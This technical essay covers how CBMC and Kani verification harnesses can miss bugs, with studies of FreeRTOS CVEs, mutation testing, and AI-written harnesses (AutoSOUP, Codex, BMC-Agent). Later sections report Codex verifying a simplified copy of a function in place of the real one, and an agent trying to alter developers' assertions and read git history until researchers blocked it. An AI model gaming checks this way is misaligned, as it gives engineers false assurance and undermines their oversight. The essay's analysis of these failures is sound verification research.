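Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Unit Proofing Framework for Code-level Verification*, applied this test to FreeRTOS, whose maintainers keep CBMC harnesses alongside the code. They began with the 21 FreeRTOS vulnerabilities that the National Vulnerability Database listed in March 2024, and kept the 11 memory safety vulnerabilities that were described in enough detail to recreate. They recreated each one by deleting the input checks that the fix had added. They had also tried to build the versions from before the fixes, but most of those builds failed because of missing or incompatible dependencies.

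The maintainers' harnesses exposed five of the 11 vulnerabilities and missed six. Each vulnerability has a CVE number, its identifier in public catalogues.

| Result | Vulnerabilities | Reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | CVE-2018-16527, CVE-2018-16600, CVE-2018-16603 | input model too narrow |
| Missed | CVE-2018-16523 | division-by-zero check turned off |
| Missed | CVE-2018-16524 | function model did not check a pointer |
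| Missed | CVE-2018-16525 | harness out of date |
| Exposed | CVE-2018-16526, CVE-2018-16599, CVE-2018-16601, CVE-2018-16602, CVE-2021-31571 | |

Eleven cases from one project are too few to estimate a general failure rate. But ten of them have CVE numbers from 2018, and the FreeRTOS harnesses that the same group examined in a later study date from 2020. The engineers therefore probably wrote harnesses for functions with known past vulnerabilities, and about half of those harnesses would not have detected the vulnerability if it had come back.

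### Packets that were never too short

CVE-2018-16527 occurs only when a packet ends before its header is complete. The harness assumed the packet contained the whole header, so CBMC never checked a truncated one. Amusuo and colleagues put CVE-2018-16600 and CVE-2018-16603 in the same category.

A restriction like this can look quite innocent. FreeRTOS's *Add CBMC proof for prvProcessEthernetPacket* contains a short harness that sets up its input as follows:

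```c
NetworkBufferDescriptor_t * const pxNetworkBuffer =
    pxGetNetworkBufferWithDescriptor( ipTOTAL_ETHERNET_FRAME_SIZE, 0 );
__CPROVER_assume( pxNetworkBuffer != NULL );
```

The harness's only assume statement requires the buffer to exist, but the call above it is more restrictive because it always requests a buffer the size of a full Ethernet frame. If the function read 30 bytes of a 20-byte packet, this harness would probably not reveal the error.

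If the fixed function rejects truncated packets in a separate branch, deleting that branch raises this harness's coverage, just as the faulty `lookup` had higher coverage than the correct one.

### Three other ways to miss a vulnerability

CVE-2018-16523 is a division by zero. CBMC can insert an assertion before every division, but this harness had that check turned off, and Amusuo and colleagues could not tell why. An early version of the proof directory suggests that the reason was a difference between the two build systems FreeRTOS then used for its proofs. The shared settings for one included a division-by-zero check, while those for the other listed only array-bounds and pointer checks. Allowing a wider range of inputs would not have exposed the bug, because there was no assertion for them to violate. CBMC has turned this check on by default since version 6.

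In CVE-2018-16524, the target function computes a pointer outside its buffer but doesn't use it. It passes the pointer to a second function, which uses it. The harness replaced the second function with a model that never checked the pointer, which removed the only place where verification could have failed.

A function model can avoid this by asserting whatever the original function needs from its caller. FreeRTOS did so in an early harness for parsing DNS replies, the messages that tell a device which internet address belongs to a name. The harness's model of `prvReadNameField` begins with this assertion:

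```c
__CPROVER_assert( xSourceLen == 0 ||
    ( buffer <= pucByte && pucByte < buffer + buffer_size ),
    "pucByte valid pointer" );
```

The models in the Ethernet harness have weaker assertions. The model of IP packet processing asserts only that its two pointers are not null, so a pointer past the end of a buffer would pass. According to a comment, another proof has already shown that the real function is memory-safe. But that proof depends on the assumptions in its own harness, and the null checks are too weak to show that this caller meets them.

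CVE-2018-16525 was in a function whose signature (its declared parameters and return type) had changed after the engineers wrote the harness. The harness still called the function in its old form, for which CBMC could not find any code. At the time, CBMC only issued a warning in such cases and continued, so the run passed without the real function in the formula, and would have passed whatever code the function contained. The coverage report didn't reveal the problem because it counted only code that the harness could reach.

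After Amusuo and colleagues reported this, CBMC's default changed so that a call to an undefined function now produces an error. They wrote in the first version of their paper that the change led to many edits across Amazon's projects that use CBMC, which suggests FreeRTOS was not the only project with calls to missing functions.

### What the repaired harnesses found

After the researchers repaired the harnesses, CBMC exposed all 11 vulnerabilities. The harness that had stopped matching its function also exposed a new one, CVE-2024-38373, which they rate as high severity.

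The flaw appears to be the one that a FreeRTOS pull request fixed in the DNS parser, with thanks to Amusuo and two others at Purdue University. A DNS reply states how long each domain name is. If an attacker sent a reply that overstated a name's length, the parser could read past the end of the reply.

A harness error in FreeRTOS, unlike those in AWS C Common, hid a bug, so a function with an exploitable flaw had been passing verification.

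### Two harnesses with very low coverage

In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) compared eight FreeRTOS harnesses with their own harnesses for the same functions. The maintainers' harness for incoming TCP packets covered only 10.76% of the code because an incorrect assumption had fixed the packet length at an invalid value.

One wrong length can have this effect if the function returns early for packets that are too short. An `assert(false)` just before the call would not expose the problem, because it would fail just as it would in a correct harness. The assertion has to go inside the function, after the early return.

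The harness for parsing DNS replies covered 5.75%, which Amusuo and colleagues attribute to a similar fault. They also criticize its fixed-size packet buffer, when another FreeRTOS harness allows any length up to a limit.

The early DNS harness, apparently a forerunner of this one, shows why an engineer might use a fixed buffer size. Its buffer has 40 bytes, including 12 for the DNS header. According to a comment, the parser loops over the buffer, so the buffer size must be limited to limit the loops. With 40 bytes, the formulas in the comments give bounds of 6 and 12 for the two main loops.

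In the survey by Kolyakov and colleagues, most cases of coverage below 50% had a harmless explanation. Coverage of 5% or 10% is a much stronger warning. Amusuo and colleagues argue that the TCP error would have been found if anyone had used coverage to decide when the harness was finished.

### Starting with no assumptions

The 2025 study proposes a procedure for writing harnesses that does use coverage in this way. Engineers usually try to describe a function's surroundings correctly from the outset, which requires a specification or a good knowledge of the project. In the proposed procedure, the writer starts with almost nothing and lets CBMC's reports show what is missing:

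1. Write a harness that creates the inputs, allocates memory for pointers and calls the target function. Set every loop bound to 1.
2. Run it. If the build fails or the solver does not finish, find the cause and deal with it, for example by replacing a complex function with a simple model.
3. Read the coverage report. Raise loop bounds and minimum buffer sizes until the harness covers every reachable line.
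4. Read the memory-safety violations. If a violation comes from a value that the writer believes cannot occur, add the weakest assumption that removes it. If it is a real bug, fix the bug.

The harness is finished when CBMC terminates, every reachable line is covered, and every violation is explained. The TCP harness would have failed at step 3. The procedure also records the reason for each assumption, which is the violation it removed.

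To test the procedure, the researchers wrote 73 harnesses for FreeRTOS and three other operating systems for small devices: Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT. One researcher chose functions with known past defects. The others wrote the harnesses knowing that each function had once been defective, but no details of the defect. The team then put 89 defects back into the code.

| Outcome | Defects |
|---|---|
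| Exposed by the harness as written | 66 |
| Exposed after raising a loop bound or string length | 5 |
| Exposed after adding another source file to the check | 3 |
| Missed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons, such as a library function that CBMC does not support | 5 |

The five defects in the second row show a weakness of coverage as a stopping rule. Most of them involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. Copying one byte into a 16-byte buffer covers the whole loop, but the overflow happens only at the seventeenth byte. The writers raised a bound only when coverage required it, so they stopped too early. Unwinding assertions would fail at such a loop, but the criteria for a finished harness include only coverage and memory-safety violations.

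The three defects in the next row resemble CVE-2018-16524. The bad memory access was in a function in another file, which the harness had left out. The maintainers' own FreeRTOS harnesses have an advantage here because they include every file that the target function can reach, but they take longer to run and have more variables to model. Of the ten defects missed because CBMC ran out of memory, six needed another file, which made the formula too large.

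The new harnesses also found 19 previously unknown defects, 17 of which were reads or writes outside a buffer. None were in FreeRTOS, probably because its maintainers had already verified the relevant functions. So even harnesses that miss half of a set of old vulnerabilities seem useful.

The median harness took 72 minutes to write and checked 185 lines of code. The researchers timed only the last 21 harnesses, after practising on the first 52, and did not count the time spent setting up each operating system's build.

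### Assuming a real bug away

Step 4 looks risky. The writer sees a failure and adds an assumption that makes it disappear, which is also what someone would do to hide a bug on purpose. An introductory example in the 2025 study shows how close the two are. Shortened, it looks like this:

```c
int targetFunc(char *data, size_t len) {
  context *ctx = get_current_ctx();
  memcpy(ctx->payload, data, len);    /* payload holds CONSTANT bytes */
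}

void harness() {
  size_t len;
  __CPROVER_assume(len <= CONSTANT);
  /* ... allocate data ... */
  targetFunc(data, len);
}
```

CBMC reports that the copy can run past the end of `payload` unless the harness assumes `len <= CONSTANT`. The function doesn't check this bound itself, so if a caller takes `len` from a network packet without checking it, the copy can still overrun `payload` even though the function passed.

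The researchers treated every such assumption as a claim about the rest of the program. After deriving one, they looked at the callers and other functions that supply the value, and reported a defect if any of them could break the assumption. They also reported a defect when the violation came from a field that the function had read from its input and never validated.

This is the right check, but they did it by hand and not for every assumption. They had no tool for it, so they prioritized assumptions that seemed unlikely to hold, based on "experience and intuition". About 55% of the assumptions on variables required only that a pointer not be null, and those are easy to accept without checking.

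The 66 exposed defects don't settle whether this is good enough. The writers built each harness while the known defect was fixed, so CBMC never reported that defect to them at step 4, and they never had to decide whether to assume it away. The result shows that assumptions derived from repaired code usually leave enough inputs to catch the bug if it returns. The 19 new defects are better evidence, because they were in the code while the writers worked and the writers recognized them as bugs. We don't know how many other bugs the writers mistook for impossible inputs.

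Any bug in newly generated code is there from the start. If someone follows the four steps for the unrepaired `lookup` function from the table example, the open harness fails, and the weakest assumption that removes the failure is `i < 16`. With that assumption, the harness terminates, covers every line and leaves no violation, so it meets all three criteria for being finished. The repaired function would also pass, but without the assumption. A grader that uses this procedure, or a system such as *AutoSOUP* (2026) that automates harness writing, therefore has to check each assumption against the callers or the task description before it accepts a pass.

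### Mutants in place of known vulnerabilities

New code has no past vulnerabilities to put back, so engineers can instead use mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain one small deliberate change. A mutation tool makes them by swapping a comparison operator, altering a constant or deleting a statement. *How Verified is My Code?* (Groce, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015) used mutants to examine CBMC harnesses. A harness kills a mutant if verification fails on it; otherwise, the mutant survives.

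In ordinary testing, a mutant may survive because no test happened to use the right input. A model checker doesn't rely on hand-picked inputs, so a surviving mutant means that the assumptions are too strong, the assertions are too weak or the size limit is too low, unless the mutation didn't change the program's behaviour.

The paper's main example is a quicksort function taken from the web. Its harness sorts an arbitrary array and asserts that the result is in order. The tool produced 81 mutants, of which 75 compiled.

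| Maximum array length | Surviving mutants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71 |
| 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 8 |

All three runs on the original function would have printed the same success message. At length 1, that message is almost no evidence of correctness, because an array with one element is always sorted. Groce and colleagues suggest raising the limit until another increase kills no more mutants. Length 4 killed one more mutant but took nearly nine hours.

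One of the eight survivors at length 3 lacked a line of the code that swaps two elements:

```c
t = a[i];  /* a[i] = a[j];  deleted */  a[j] = t;
```

Given the array 5, 8, −3, this version returns 5, 8, 8. The result is in order, so the assertion holds even though the −3 is gone. The harness did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Groce and colleagues added an assertion that an arbitrary value occurs equally often in both arrays, which covers every value because CBMC tries them all. The improved harness killed the mutant at length 3.

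### Mutants that change nothing

Two other surviving mutants replaced `while(1)` with `while(-1)` and `while((1)+1)`. All three loops run forever, so no harness can distinguish these "equivalent mutants" from the original code. A tool can discard some equivalent mutants by comparing the compiled programs, but a person has to examine the rest, including six of the eight quicksort survivors.

Equivalent mutants make it hard to grade a harness by the share of mutants it kills. The harness for a linked-list function killed only 81% because some of the code was redundant, so changing it had no effect. The surviving mutants led the researchers to remove an entire branch. A grader that required 90% would have rejected a good harness. It makes more sense to have someone investigate each surviving mutant, which is practical only when the verified code is small.

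A mutant may also survive because the proof passes vacuously. Groce and colleagues applied their method to a harness for a simple version of read-copy-update, a mechanism in the Linux kernel that lets programs read data while others change it. The first harness killed only 10 of 169 mutants. Many of the survivors had altered the locking so that CBMC had no valid execution left to examine. Another version, which used CBMC's built-in locks, caught the bugs its author had planted by hand but killed no mutants. The researchers did not know whether the harness or CBMC was at fault. Catching a few hand-picked bugs therefore seems to be weak evidence that a harness works.

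### Changing the harness too

The same tool can mutate the harness. For the improved quicksort harness, 59 mutants compiled. Forty of them rejected the correct function, ten killed fewer of the function's mutants than the original harness did, and nine made no difference.

One of the ten is a typical over-constrained harness. It changes the assumption `s <= SIZE` to `s < SIZE`, which excludes the longest arrays, and kills 19 fewer mutants. Another deletes the line `prev = a[i]`, so it compares each element only with the first. It kills only four fewer mutants, and coverage of the quicksort code would not reveal the mistake.

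Mutants can also expose assumptions hidden in the target function. FreeRTOS's early shared settings turn every `configPRECONDITION` into an assume statement when CBMC builds the code. Groce and colleagues similarly turned an assertion into an assumption in a text-search function from Mozilla's JavaScript engine. The function begins by asserting that the search pattern has a valid length. Many mutants of that condition then survived, including some that discarded too many inputs. The researchers rewrote the function to return a special value for invalid input and let the harness supply such input. This and an earlier improvement to the harness raised the share of killed mutants from 72.3% to 89.2%, and the six surviving mutants were equivalent to the original for all valid inputs.

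### Which function to mutate

Which version of the code is mutated matters a lot to a grader. The repaired table function begins with `if (i >= 16) return -1;`, and the unrepaired one has no check.

| Change | Open harness | In-range harness | Impossible harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired function: delete the check | fails | passes | passes |
| Repaired function: `i >= 16` becomes `i > 16` | fails | passes | passes |
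| Repaired function: `i >= 16` becomes `i > 15` (equivalent) | passes | passes | passes |
| Unrepaired function: `table[i]` becomes `table[i + 1]` | fails | fails | passes |

In the first two rows, the in-range harness wrongly accepts two functions that read outside the table. In the last row, it kills the mutant because an index of 15 now reads entry 16, which doesn't exist. A grader that made mutants only from the unrepaired function could therefore give this harness a good score, even though the harness hid the function's actual bug. The unrepaired function has no check to delete, so mutants that test for the missing check have to come from a correct reference solution.

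## AutoSOUP and Codex: what happens when an AI model writes the harness

In May 2026 the same research group published an experiment comparing AutoSOUP, its system for automating the four-step procedure for writing harnesses, with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. The code still contained known bugs, and the AI models had to decide whether to add assumptions that would hide them. The people who tested the procedure never had to make that decision.

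### The functions and the instructions

The functions come from Zephyr, RIOT, Contiki-NG and FreeRTOS, the same four operating systems for small devices as before. For each of the first three, the researchers took 20 vulnerabilities with a public location and fix from the National Vulnerability Database. They undid the fixes, which put 60 vulnerabilities back into 57 functions, and ran AutoSOUP and Codex on all 57. *AutoSOUP* also reports results for 84 functions from modules that handle untrusted data, such as Bluetooth and USB, and for 20 FreeRTOS functions that already had harnesses from the maintainers.

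The experiment used GPT-5.3-Codex at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026) called it the most capable coding model of its kind to date.

The Codex prompt stated the goal and five criteria. A harness should compile and verify the intended function, finish within the time and memory limits, cover as much reachable code as possible, neither hide real violations nor produce false ones, and be easy for engineers to maintain. The prompt didn't explain how to avoid hiding violations, and it gave no advice on which files to include, how far to unroll loops or how to model the rest of the system.

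Codex wrote none of the code under test, and the researchers graded only its harnesses. Its errors are therefore mistakes in writing harnesses, not attempts to get its own code accepted.

| Result | AutoSOUP | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Finished writing a harness | 53 of 57 | 56 of 57 |
| CBMC run completed | 55 of 57 | 40 of 57 |
| Harness compiled and checked the intended function | 53 of 57 (93%) | 18 of 57 (31.6%) |
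| Vulnerabilities exposed | 40 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Average time to write a harness | 130 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average cost of model use | $3.00 | $0.80 |

The AutoSOUP column is for the version that checks only the file containing the target function and replaces everything else with models. A second version, which also includes neighbouring files, exposed 39 vulnerabilities, and its harnesses took about six hours each.

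### Verifying a copy of the function

CBMC finished running on 40 of Codex's harnesses, but only 18 harnesses checked the intended function, so at least 22 of the completed runs checked something else.

Code from an embedded operating system rarely compiles on its own because it needs the right headers, macros and configuration settings, which Codex often failed to supply. In other cases, verification failed because Codex chose loop bounds that were too large or modelled the function's environment incompletely. It then wrote a simpler version of the function and verified that instead.

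An invented harness for the table example shows why this is a problem:

```c
int lookup_simple(uint8_t i) {
  if (i >= 16) return -1;      /* the real lookup has no such check */
  return table[i];
}
void harness(void) { lookup_simple(nondet_uint8_t()); }
```

This harness has no assume statement, so it allows all 256 indices. It covers every line of the copy, and verification succeeds, but the real `lookup` still reads outside the table. A copy can also hide a bug by leaving out the faulty branch rather than adding a check.

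Coverage and cover statements can't reveal the substitution if they refer only to the copy. Putting `assert(false)` on the first line of the real function will expose it, because the run still passes. The same test would have caught the FreeRTOS harness that called an outdated version of its target.

AutoSOUP guards against such substitutions by compiling the original source file and extracting the function calls from the compiled program. If the harness doesn't call the target function, AutoSOUP rejects it. Checking only for the function's name would not be enough, because a copy can have the same name.

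### Why Codex missed 43 vulnerabilities

| Outcome for the 60 vulnerabilities | AutoSOUP | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 40 | 17 |
| CBMC ran out of time or memory | 1 | 17 |
| Inaccurate model of the surroundings | 2 | 14 |
| Compilation error | 3 | 6 |
| Relevant code left out | 3 | 2 |
| Harness did not check the target | 0 | 2 |
| Loop bound too low | 1 | 0 |
| Not triggerable in the project | 6 | 1 |
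| Beyond what CBMC can detect | 4 | 1 |

In 23 of Codex's misses, the harness didn't compile or CBMC ran out of resources. A grader can see these failures and discard the run. The 14 misses in the third row are harder to notice, because the harness was often over-constrained and could still pass.

The number 14 is approximate because the two sets of results are not fully consistent. Three functions contain two vulnerabilities each, so Codex's 18 valid harnesses can account for at most 21 vulnerabilities. Yet the table attributes only 25 misses to compilation errors, exhausted resources and harnesses that didn't check the target, which leaves 35 vulnerabilities. The researchers may have classified some of the simplified copies as inaccurate models, or credited a copy that still contained the bug.

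AutoSOUP also adds assumptions to make failures disappear, but it missed only two vulnerabilities because of an inaccurate model. The bugs were present in the code while AutoSOUP wrote the harnesses, so this is better evidence about whether harness writers assume bugs away than the earlier study of human writers could provide.

The six vulnerabilities that could not be triggered may not be misses. In each case, AutoSOUP reached the faulty line and found the condition needed to make it safe, but other code or the default configuration already guaranteed that condition. Whether such a function should pass depends on whether the grader is judging the whole program or the function alone.

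For comparison, the researchers also ran Seeker, an automated verifier that uses expert-written precondition templates. Seeker returned an error or timed out on 35 of the 57 functions, but exposed 25 vulnerabilities, eight more than Codex. The count slightly favors Seeker because the researchers accepted any violation on the vulnerable line as a success, whereas AutoSOUP's reports had to meet stricter conditions.

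### More verified properties from less coverage

Codex's harnesses covered about half as many lines as AutoSOUP's, yet CBMC reported more verified properties for them. This is because CBMC counts a property (usually an assertion it has inserted) as verified even when no execution reaches it, so one report can contain hundreds of vacuous passes.

The averages show how large the effect could be. The last row is an estimate that assumes properties are spread evenly over the lines of code:

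| Average per harness | Codex | AutoSOUP, one file | AutoSOUP, neighbouring files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in reachable functions | 132.5 | 126.1 | 418.9 |
| Lines covered | 57.8 (44%) | 108.8 (86%) | 147.4 (35%) |
| Properties | 468.3 | 382.4 | 1,187.2 |
| Counted as verified | 465.1 | 369.5 | 1,185.3 |
| Estimated number verified on covered lines | 201 | 317 | 416 |

If executions reach 44% of Codex's 468.3 properties, they reach about 204. The 3.2 properties that failed must be among these, because a property can fail only if an execution reaches it. That leaves about 201 properties that CBMC checked and found to hold. The other 264 or so count as verified only because no execution reached them. The same calculation gives 317 properties that hold for AutoSOUP's one-file version. Codex is ahead by 96 verified properties in CBMC's count but behind by 116 in this estimate.

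The estimate is rough because properties cluster on lines that access memory and because each average covers only that system's successful runs. The columns therefore cover different sets of functions, and Codex's count may be higher partly because its functions contain more properties.

The inflated count also affects AutoSOUP. Its wider version has 99.8% of properties verified, the highest share in the table, but covers only 35% of the lines. By the same estimate, about 770 of its 1,185 verified properties are in code that no execution reached. The researchers attribute most of the uncovered code to statements that the harness could not reach in functions it can call. These statements may be irrelevant to the target, but AutoSOUP shouldn't get credit for verifying properties in them.

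A grader that rewards the number or percentage of verified properties favours harnesses that exercise less of the code. With CBMC, the grader can avoid this by matching the properties against the separate coverage report and counting only those on lines that some execution reached. The grader would still miss an assumption such as `i < 16`.

### How AutoSOUP accepts an assumption

AutoSOUP tries to avoid over-constrained harnesses by starting with few restrictions. Ordinary inputs can take any value, and pointers refer to valid objects with arbitrary contents. It replaces functions outside the chosen files with stubs that return arbitrary values. A conventional program controls the sequence of steps and gives the AI model small tasks, such as finding the right build settings or proposing one precondition. The program checks each result before using it.

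Next, AutoSOUP looks for properties that no execution has reached. The AI model determines whether the cause is a low loop bound, a build setting or an incomplete function model, and proposes a repair. AutoSOUP accepts the repair only if it covers the unreached code without reducing total coverage.

AutoSOUP adds a step for loops such as those that copy strings, where the human writers had relied on coverage alone and stopped too early. The model estimates how many iterations it would take to violate a nearby property, for example by filling a buffer and writing one more byte.

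By this stage, CBMC usually reports many violations, some of which no real caller could cause. AutoSOUP takes a counterexample and asks the model for a precondition that removes the violation. It accepts the candidate only if the harness still compiles, calls the target and finishes, and neither coverage nor the number of checked properties falls. An accepted candidate must then pass a check against the real callers.

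These steps can be applied to the unrepaired `lookup`. Suppose CBMC reports a violation at index 200, and the function's only caller passes `key & 15`, which is always between 0 and 15:

| Candidate | Coverage | Check against the caller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i < 16 && i > 16` | falls to zero | not needed | rejected |
| `i == 3` | unchanged | the caller can pass 7, which is safe | weakened and checked again |
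| `i < 16` | unchanged | the caller always satisfies it | kept as an assumption |

If another caller passes a byte straight from a network packet, that byte can violate `i < 16` and cause the bad read. AutoSOUP then reports a bug.

The candidate `i == 3` shows why AutoSOUP needs both checks. It removes the violation and leaves coverage and the number of properties unchanged, even though it excludes 255 of 256 inputs. Only the check against callers reveals that it is too strong.

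Much of AutoSOUP's final result depends on these assumptions. Before it added preconditions, an average of 412.8 of 580 properties per harness were verified, or 71%. Afterwards, 531.6 of 539 were, or 99%. Average coverage fell from 139.6 to 115.8 lines, even though AutoSOUP is supposed to reject any precondition that lowers it. Some runs did not finish, so the two averages may cover different harnesses, but they don't confirm that AutoSOUP always followed this rule.

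An engineer can still review the assumptions in the harness. In the 20 FreeRTOS harnesses, AutoSOUP used 141 preconditions on variables, compared with 108 in the maintainers' versions. Most require only that a pointer not be null or that a value stay within a fixed limit.

One of these harnesses is for `prvCheckOptions`, which reads the options in a TCP packet. AutoSOUP generated the same precondition as the maintainers, that the packet contains complete Ethernet, IP and TCP headers. A similar assumption had hidden CVE-2018-16527 in another FreeRTOS harness. The precondition is justified here only if earlier code rejects shorter packets, and the match between AutoSOUP's harness and the maintainers' doesn't show that it does.

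### A caller that breaks the precondition

A bug in RIOT shows the full procedure. The function `coap_opt_put_uri_pathquery` writes the path of a web-style address into a message header. AutoSOUP began with a buffer and a text string of arbitrary sizes. As it extended coverage, CBMC reached this line in a function further down the chain of calls:

```c
memcpy(buf + n, odata, olen);
```

In real use, `buf` has a fixed size and `olen` depends on the text supplied. CBMC found an execution where the copy ran past the end of `buf`.

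AutoSOUP proposed a precondition that limited the input length, and the violation disappeared. If it had stopped there, it would have reported a pass and left the bug in RIOT. Instead, it traced the input back through the callers to `nanocoap_sock_post`, a public function that accepts a path of any length. It found no length check along the way, concluded that the precondition could be broken, and reported an out-of-bounds write. RIOT's maintainers have begun investigating the report.

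The two versions of AutoSOUP reported 63 and 99 possible violations of this kind. The researchers reviewed some of them and confirmed 20 new vulnerabilities, mostly reads and writes outside a buffer. They don't say how many they reviewed, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

Maintainers had fixed five of the 20 by the time of publication. They gave only one a CVE number, because they thought an attacker could exploit the other four only after taking over the application that uses the operating system. So even when a caller can break a precondition, people may disagree about whether the function needs to defend against that caller.

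### Who decides what callers can do

AutoSOUP uses a language model to decide whether callers satisfy a precondition. The model reads the code leading to each call, works out what must be true there, and judges whether that implies the precondition. CBMC doesn't check this reasoning. If the model wrongly concludes that a caller checks a length, AutoSOUP records a false assumption and the harness passes.

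The list of callers can also be incomplete, because the tools that build it may miss calls made through pointers, which are common. *AutoSOUP* acknowledges this and suggests that engineers supply a more accurate list. In the published algorithm, a function with no known callers keeps every accepted precondition, because there is no call that could violate one. A newly generated function would often have no callers when it is submitted.

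AutoSOUP starts permissively, but it assumes from the outset that pointers returned by outside functions are valid, because invalid ones would overload the solver. The procedure as described checks only preconditions derived from violations, so it doesn't test this assumption against the real functions. If one of them can return a null pointer and the target doesn't check for it, the harness may miss the bug, much as older versions of CBMC did when they modeled `malloc` as never failing.

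A solver can replace some of the judgement about callers. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, in which Claude Sonnet models propose preconditions and a model checker tests them. To find out whether a caller can supply index 200, BMC-Agent gives the caller arbitrary inputs and asserts that it never passes 200. If the assertion fails, the counterexample shows how the caller can pass it. BMC-Agent also asserts each proposed precondition at every known call and rejects the precondition if an assertion fails.

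Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions of VibeOS, an operating system written with substantial help from AI. Over 611 rounds of refinement, BMC-Agent rejected 95 proposed restrictions. It produced 43 bug reports, and manual review confirmed 21. It cost an estimated 15 cents per function, compared with $3 for AutoSOUP, although the two systems worked on different code and produced different kinds of results.

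BMC-Agent still relies on language models for important decisions, such as judging whether a failing state could occur in the deployed system. This judgment also guides the repair of preconditions. When the researchers removed it in a trial on 47 functions, the number of confirmed bugs fell from 11 to 1.

The solver also tests only callers within the project. Sun and colleagues describe `read_u32`, a function adapted from VibeOS that reads four bytes without checking that four are available. Every caller in the example makes sure they are, so the precondition passes. But the function is public, so an outside program could pass a shorter buffer. Sun and colleagues report that AI-written code often relies on callers for safety in this way without stating what they must guarantee.

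BMC-Agent also treats a success as inconclusive if CBMC checked no conditions at all. This would catch the absolute-value function that passed without any assertions, but not a harness with hundreds of properties in unreached code.

### How much of the difference comes from the model

AutoSOUP took 13 times as long as Codex to write an average harness. Its agents also had a tool that checked after every change whether the harness still compiled, called the target and kept its coverage. *AutoSOUP* concludes that structured refinement and validation are necessary, but the experiment can't establish that because the researchers did not give plain Codex the same checking tool or the same amount of time, either of which might have closed part of the gap.

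Counting invalid harnesses shrinks the price difference. If unsuccessful runs cost as much as successful ones, Codex cost about $2.50 per valid harness and AutoSOUP about $3.20. Someone using Codex would also have to work out which 18 of the 57 harnesses were valid.

Tests with other models suggest the workflow makes a large difference. The researchers ran AutoSOUP with two open models on 37 functions from RIOT and Contiki-NG. With Minimax M2.5, 62% of the harnesses were valid, about twice Codex's rate, at an average cost of $0.70. With GLM-5, 81% were valid, but each harness took more than 12 hours on average. Codex worked on a different set of 57 functions, so the comparison is only approximate.

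No one seems to have published a repeat of the Codex comparison with a newer model. The closest is the October 2026 study by Shanmuganathan and colleagues, who used gpt-6-luna to write CBMC harnesses for three historical bugs in curl and libuv, and the harnesses exposed all three. But gpt-6-luna worked with automatic checks on its function models and counterexamples, and three bugs are too few to compare with Codex's 17 of 60.

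On the counter example from the same study, gpt-6-luna had the opposite problem from Codex. It could write harnesses that allowed all the relevant behaviour, but struggled to make them precise enough to separate real violations from false alarms. The instructions may partly explain this, since the agent had to begin with unrestricted models and justify each restriction. The system also rejected any pass in which no execution reached the end of the harness, but it did not check whether real callers could produce the harness's starting state.

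The agent also tried to change the developers' assertions and to read earlier commits. Shanmuganathan and colleagues blocked both by making the project read-only and cutting off access to its Git history. Failed builds can explain Codex's simplified copies, but editing an assertion changes the condition the harness is supposed to check.

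## Harnesses generated by tools: Kani Autoharness, HarnessLLM and checks on function models

AutoSOUP lets a language model propose assumptions and then checks them against the callers. Kani Autoharness, an experimental feature of Kani, makes no assumptions of its own. It calls each function it checks with an arbitrary value of each parameter's type, so nobody decides which inputs to leave out.

### Inputs derived from types

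For a Rust version of the table function, the generated harness would amount to this:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_lookup() {
    let i: u8 = kani::any();
    let _ = lookup(i);
}
```

This is the open harness from the first section. The unrepaired `lookup` fails under it, and a version that handles large indices passes. A programmer who forgot about index 16 when writing the function can't repeat that mistake in the harness.

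Kani's *Automatic Harness Generation* demonstrates Autoharness on a version of `estimate_size` that panics when its argument is 1,023. The generated harness covers all 4.3 billion possible arguments, and Kani reports the panic. Kani builds the harness inside the compiler and leaves the source code unchanged.

Types don't express everything a function relies on, though. Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, distinguish two kinds of rule about values. The compiler relies on some rules, such as that a Boolean is always 0 or 1, and Autoharness generates only values that follow them. Only the library's own functions maintain the other rules. For example, Rust's `Duration` type stores a number of nanoseconds that should always be below one billion, but Autoharness may try two billion. A function that relies on the limit can then fail on a value that no correct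 caller would create.

Functions with real preconditions cause the same kind of false alarm. If `lookup` is an internal function whose callers all guarantee an index below 16, the engineer learns nothing new from a failure at index 200. The engineer can remove the alarm by attaching a contract such as `#[kani::requires(i < 16)]`, which Autoharness then assumes. But a person has then chosen the restriction, and it can be as wrong as a hand-written assume statement. If a grader runs Autoharness on submitted code without first removing its contracts, the submitter can still choose the assumptions.

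Autoharness also skips many functions because it cannot create their inputs. Each parameter's type must implement `Arbitrary`, Kani's interface for generating arbitrary values, or be one for which Kani can add an implementation automatically. Kani's release notes list automatic support for structs and enums from version 0.64.0, but Kani still cannot add an implementation to an enum if a variant has private fields or an unsupported type. Rust's growable list, `Vec`, has no ordinary `Arbitrary` implementation because it has no maximum length, as Kani's *Bounded Non-deterministic variables* explains. An experimental alternative generates lists up to a chosen size.

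Generic functions, which programmers write once for many types, are a larger gap. Autoharness skips them because it has no concrete type from which to create a value. It may still check a generic function indirectly if an eligible function calls it with a particular type.

Open inputs can also make verification slow. Delmas and colleagues report that 57 of 158 automatically generated harnesses for Hifitime exceeded a 60-second limit. The main cause was a loop in one central function, which Kani had to reanalyze for every caller.

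### Autoharness on the Rust standard library

The largest use of Autoharness is a campaign to verify Rust's standard library, which the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services launched in November 2024. It aims to prove that the library is free of undefined behaviour, which covers operations, such as out-of-bounds reads, after which Rust guarantees nothing. The version that Cook and colleagues analyzed had 33,955 functions. Contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand in sixteen months. Autoharness then produced 16,748, of which 11,970 passed.

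The pass rate depends heavily on the kind of function. The figures for other safe functions in the second column below come from subtracting the two published groups from the total:

| Kind of function | Harnesses produced | Passed | Pass rate | Passed with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,645 | 806 | 17% | 184 |
| Safe, with unsafe code inside | 1,126 | 970 | 86% | 44 |
| Other safe functions | 10,977 | 10,194 | 93% | 67 |
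| All | 16,748 | 11,970 | 71% | 295 |

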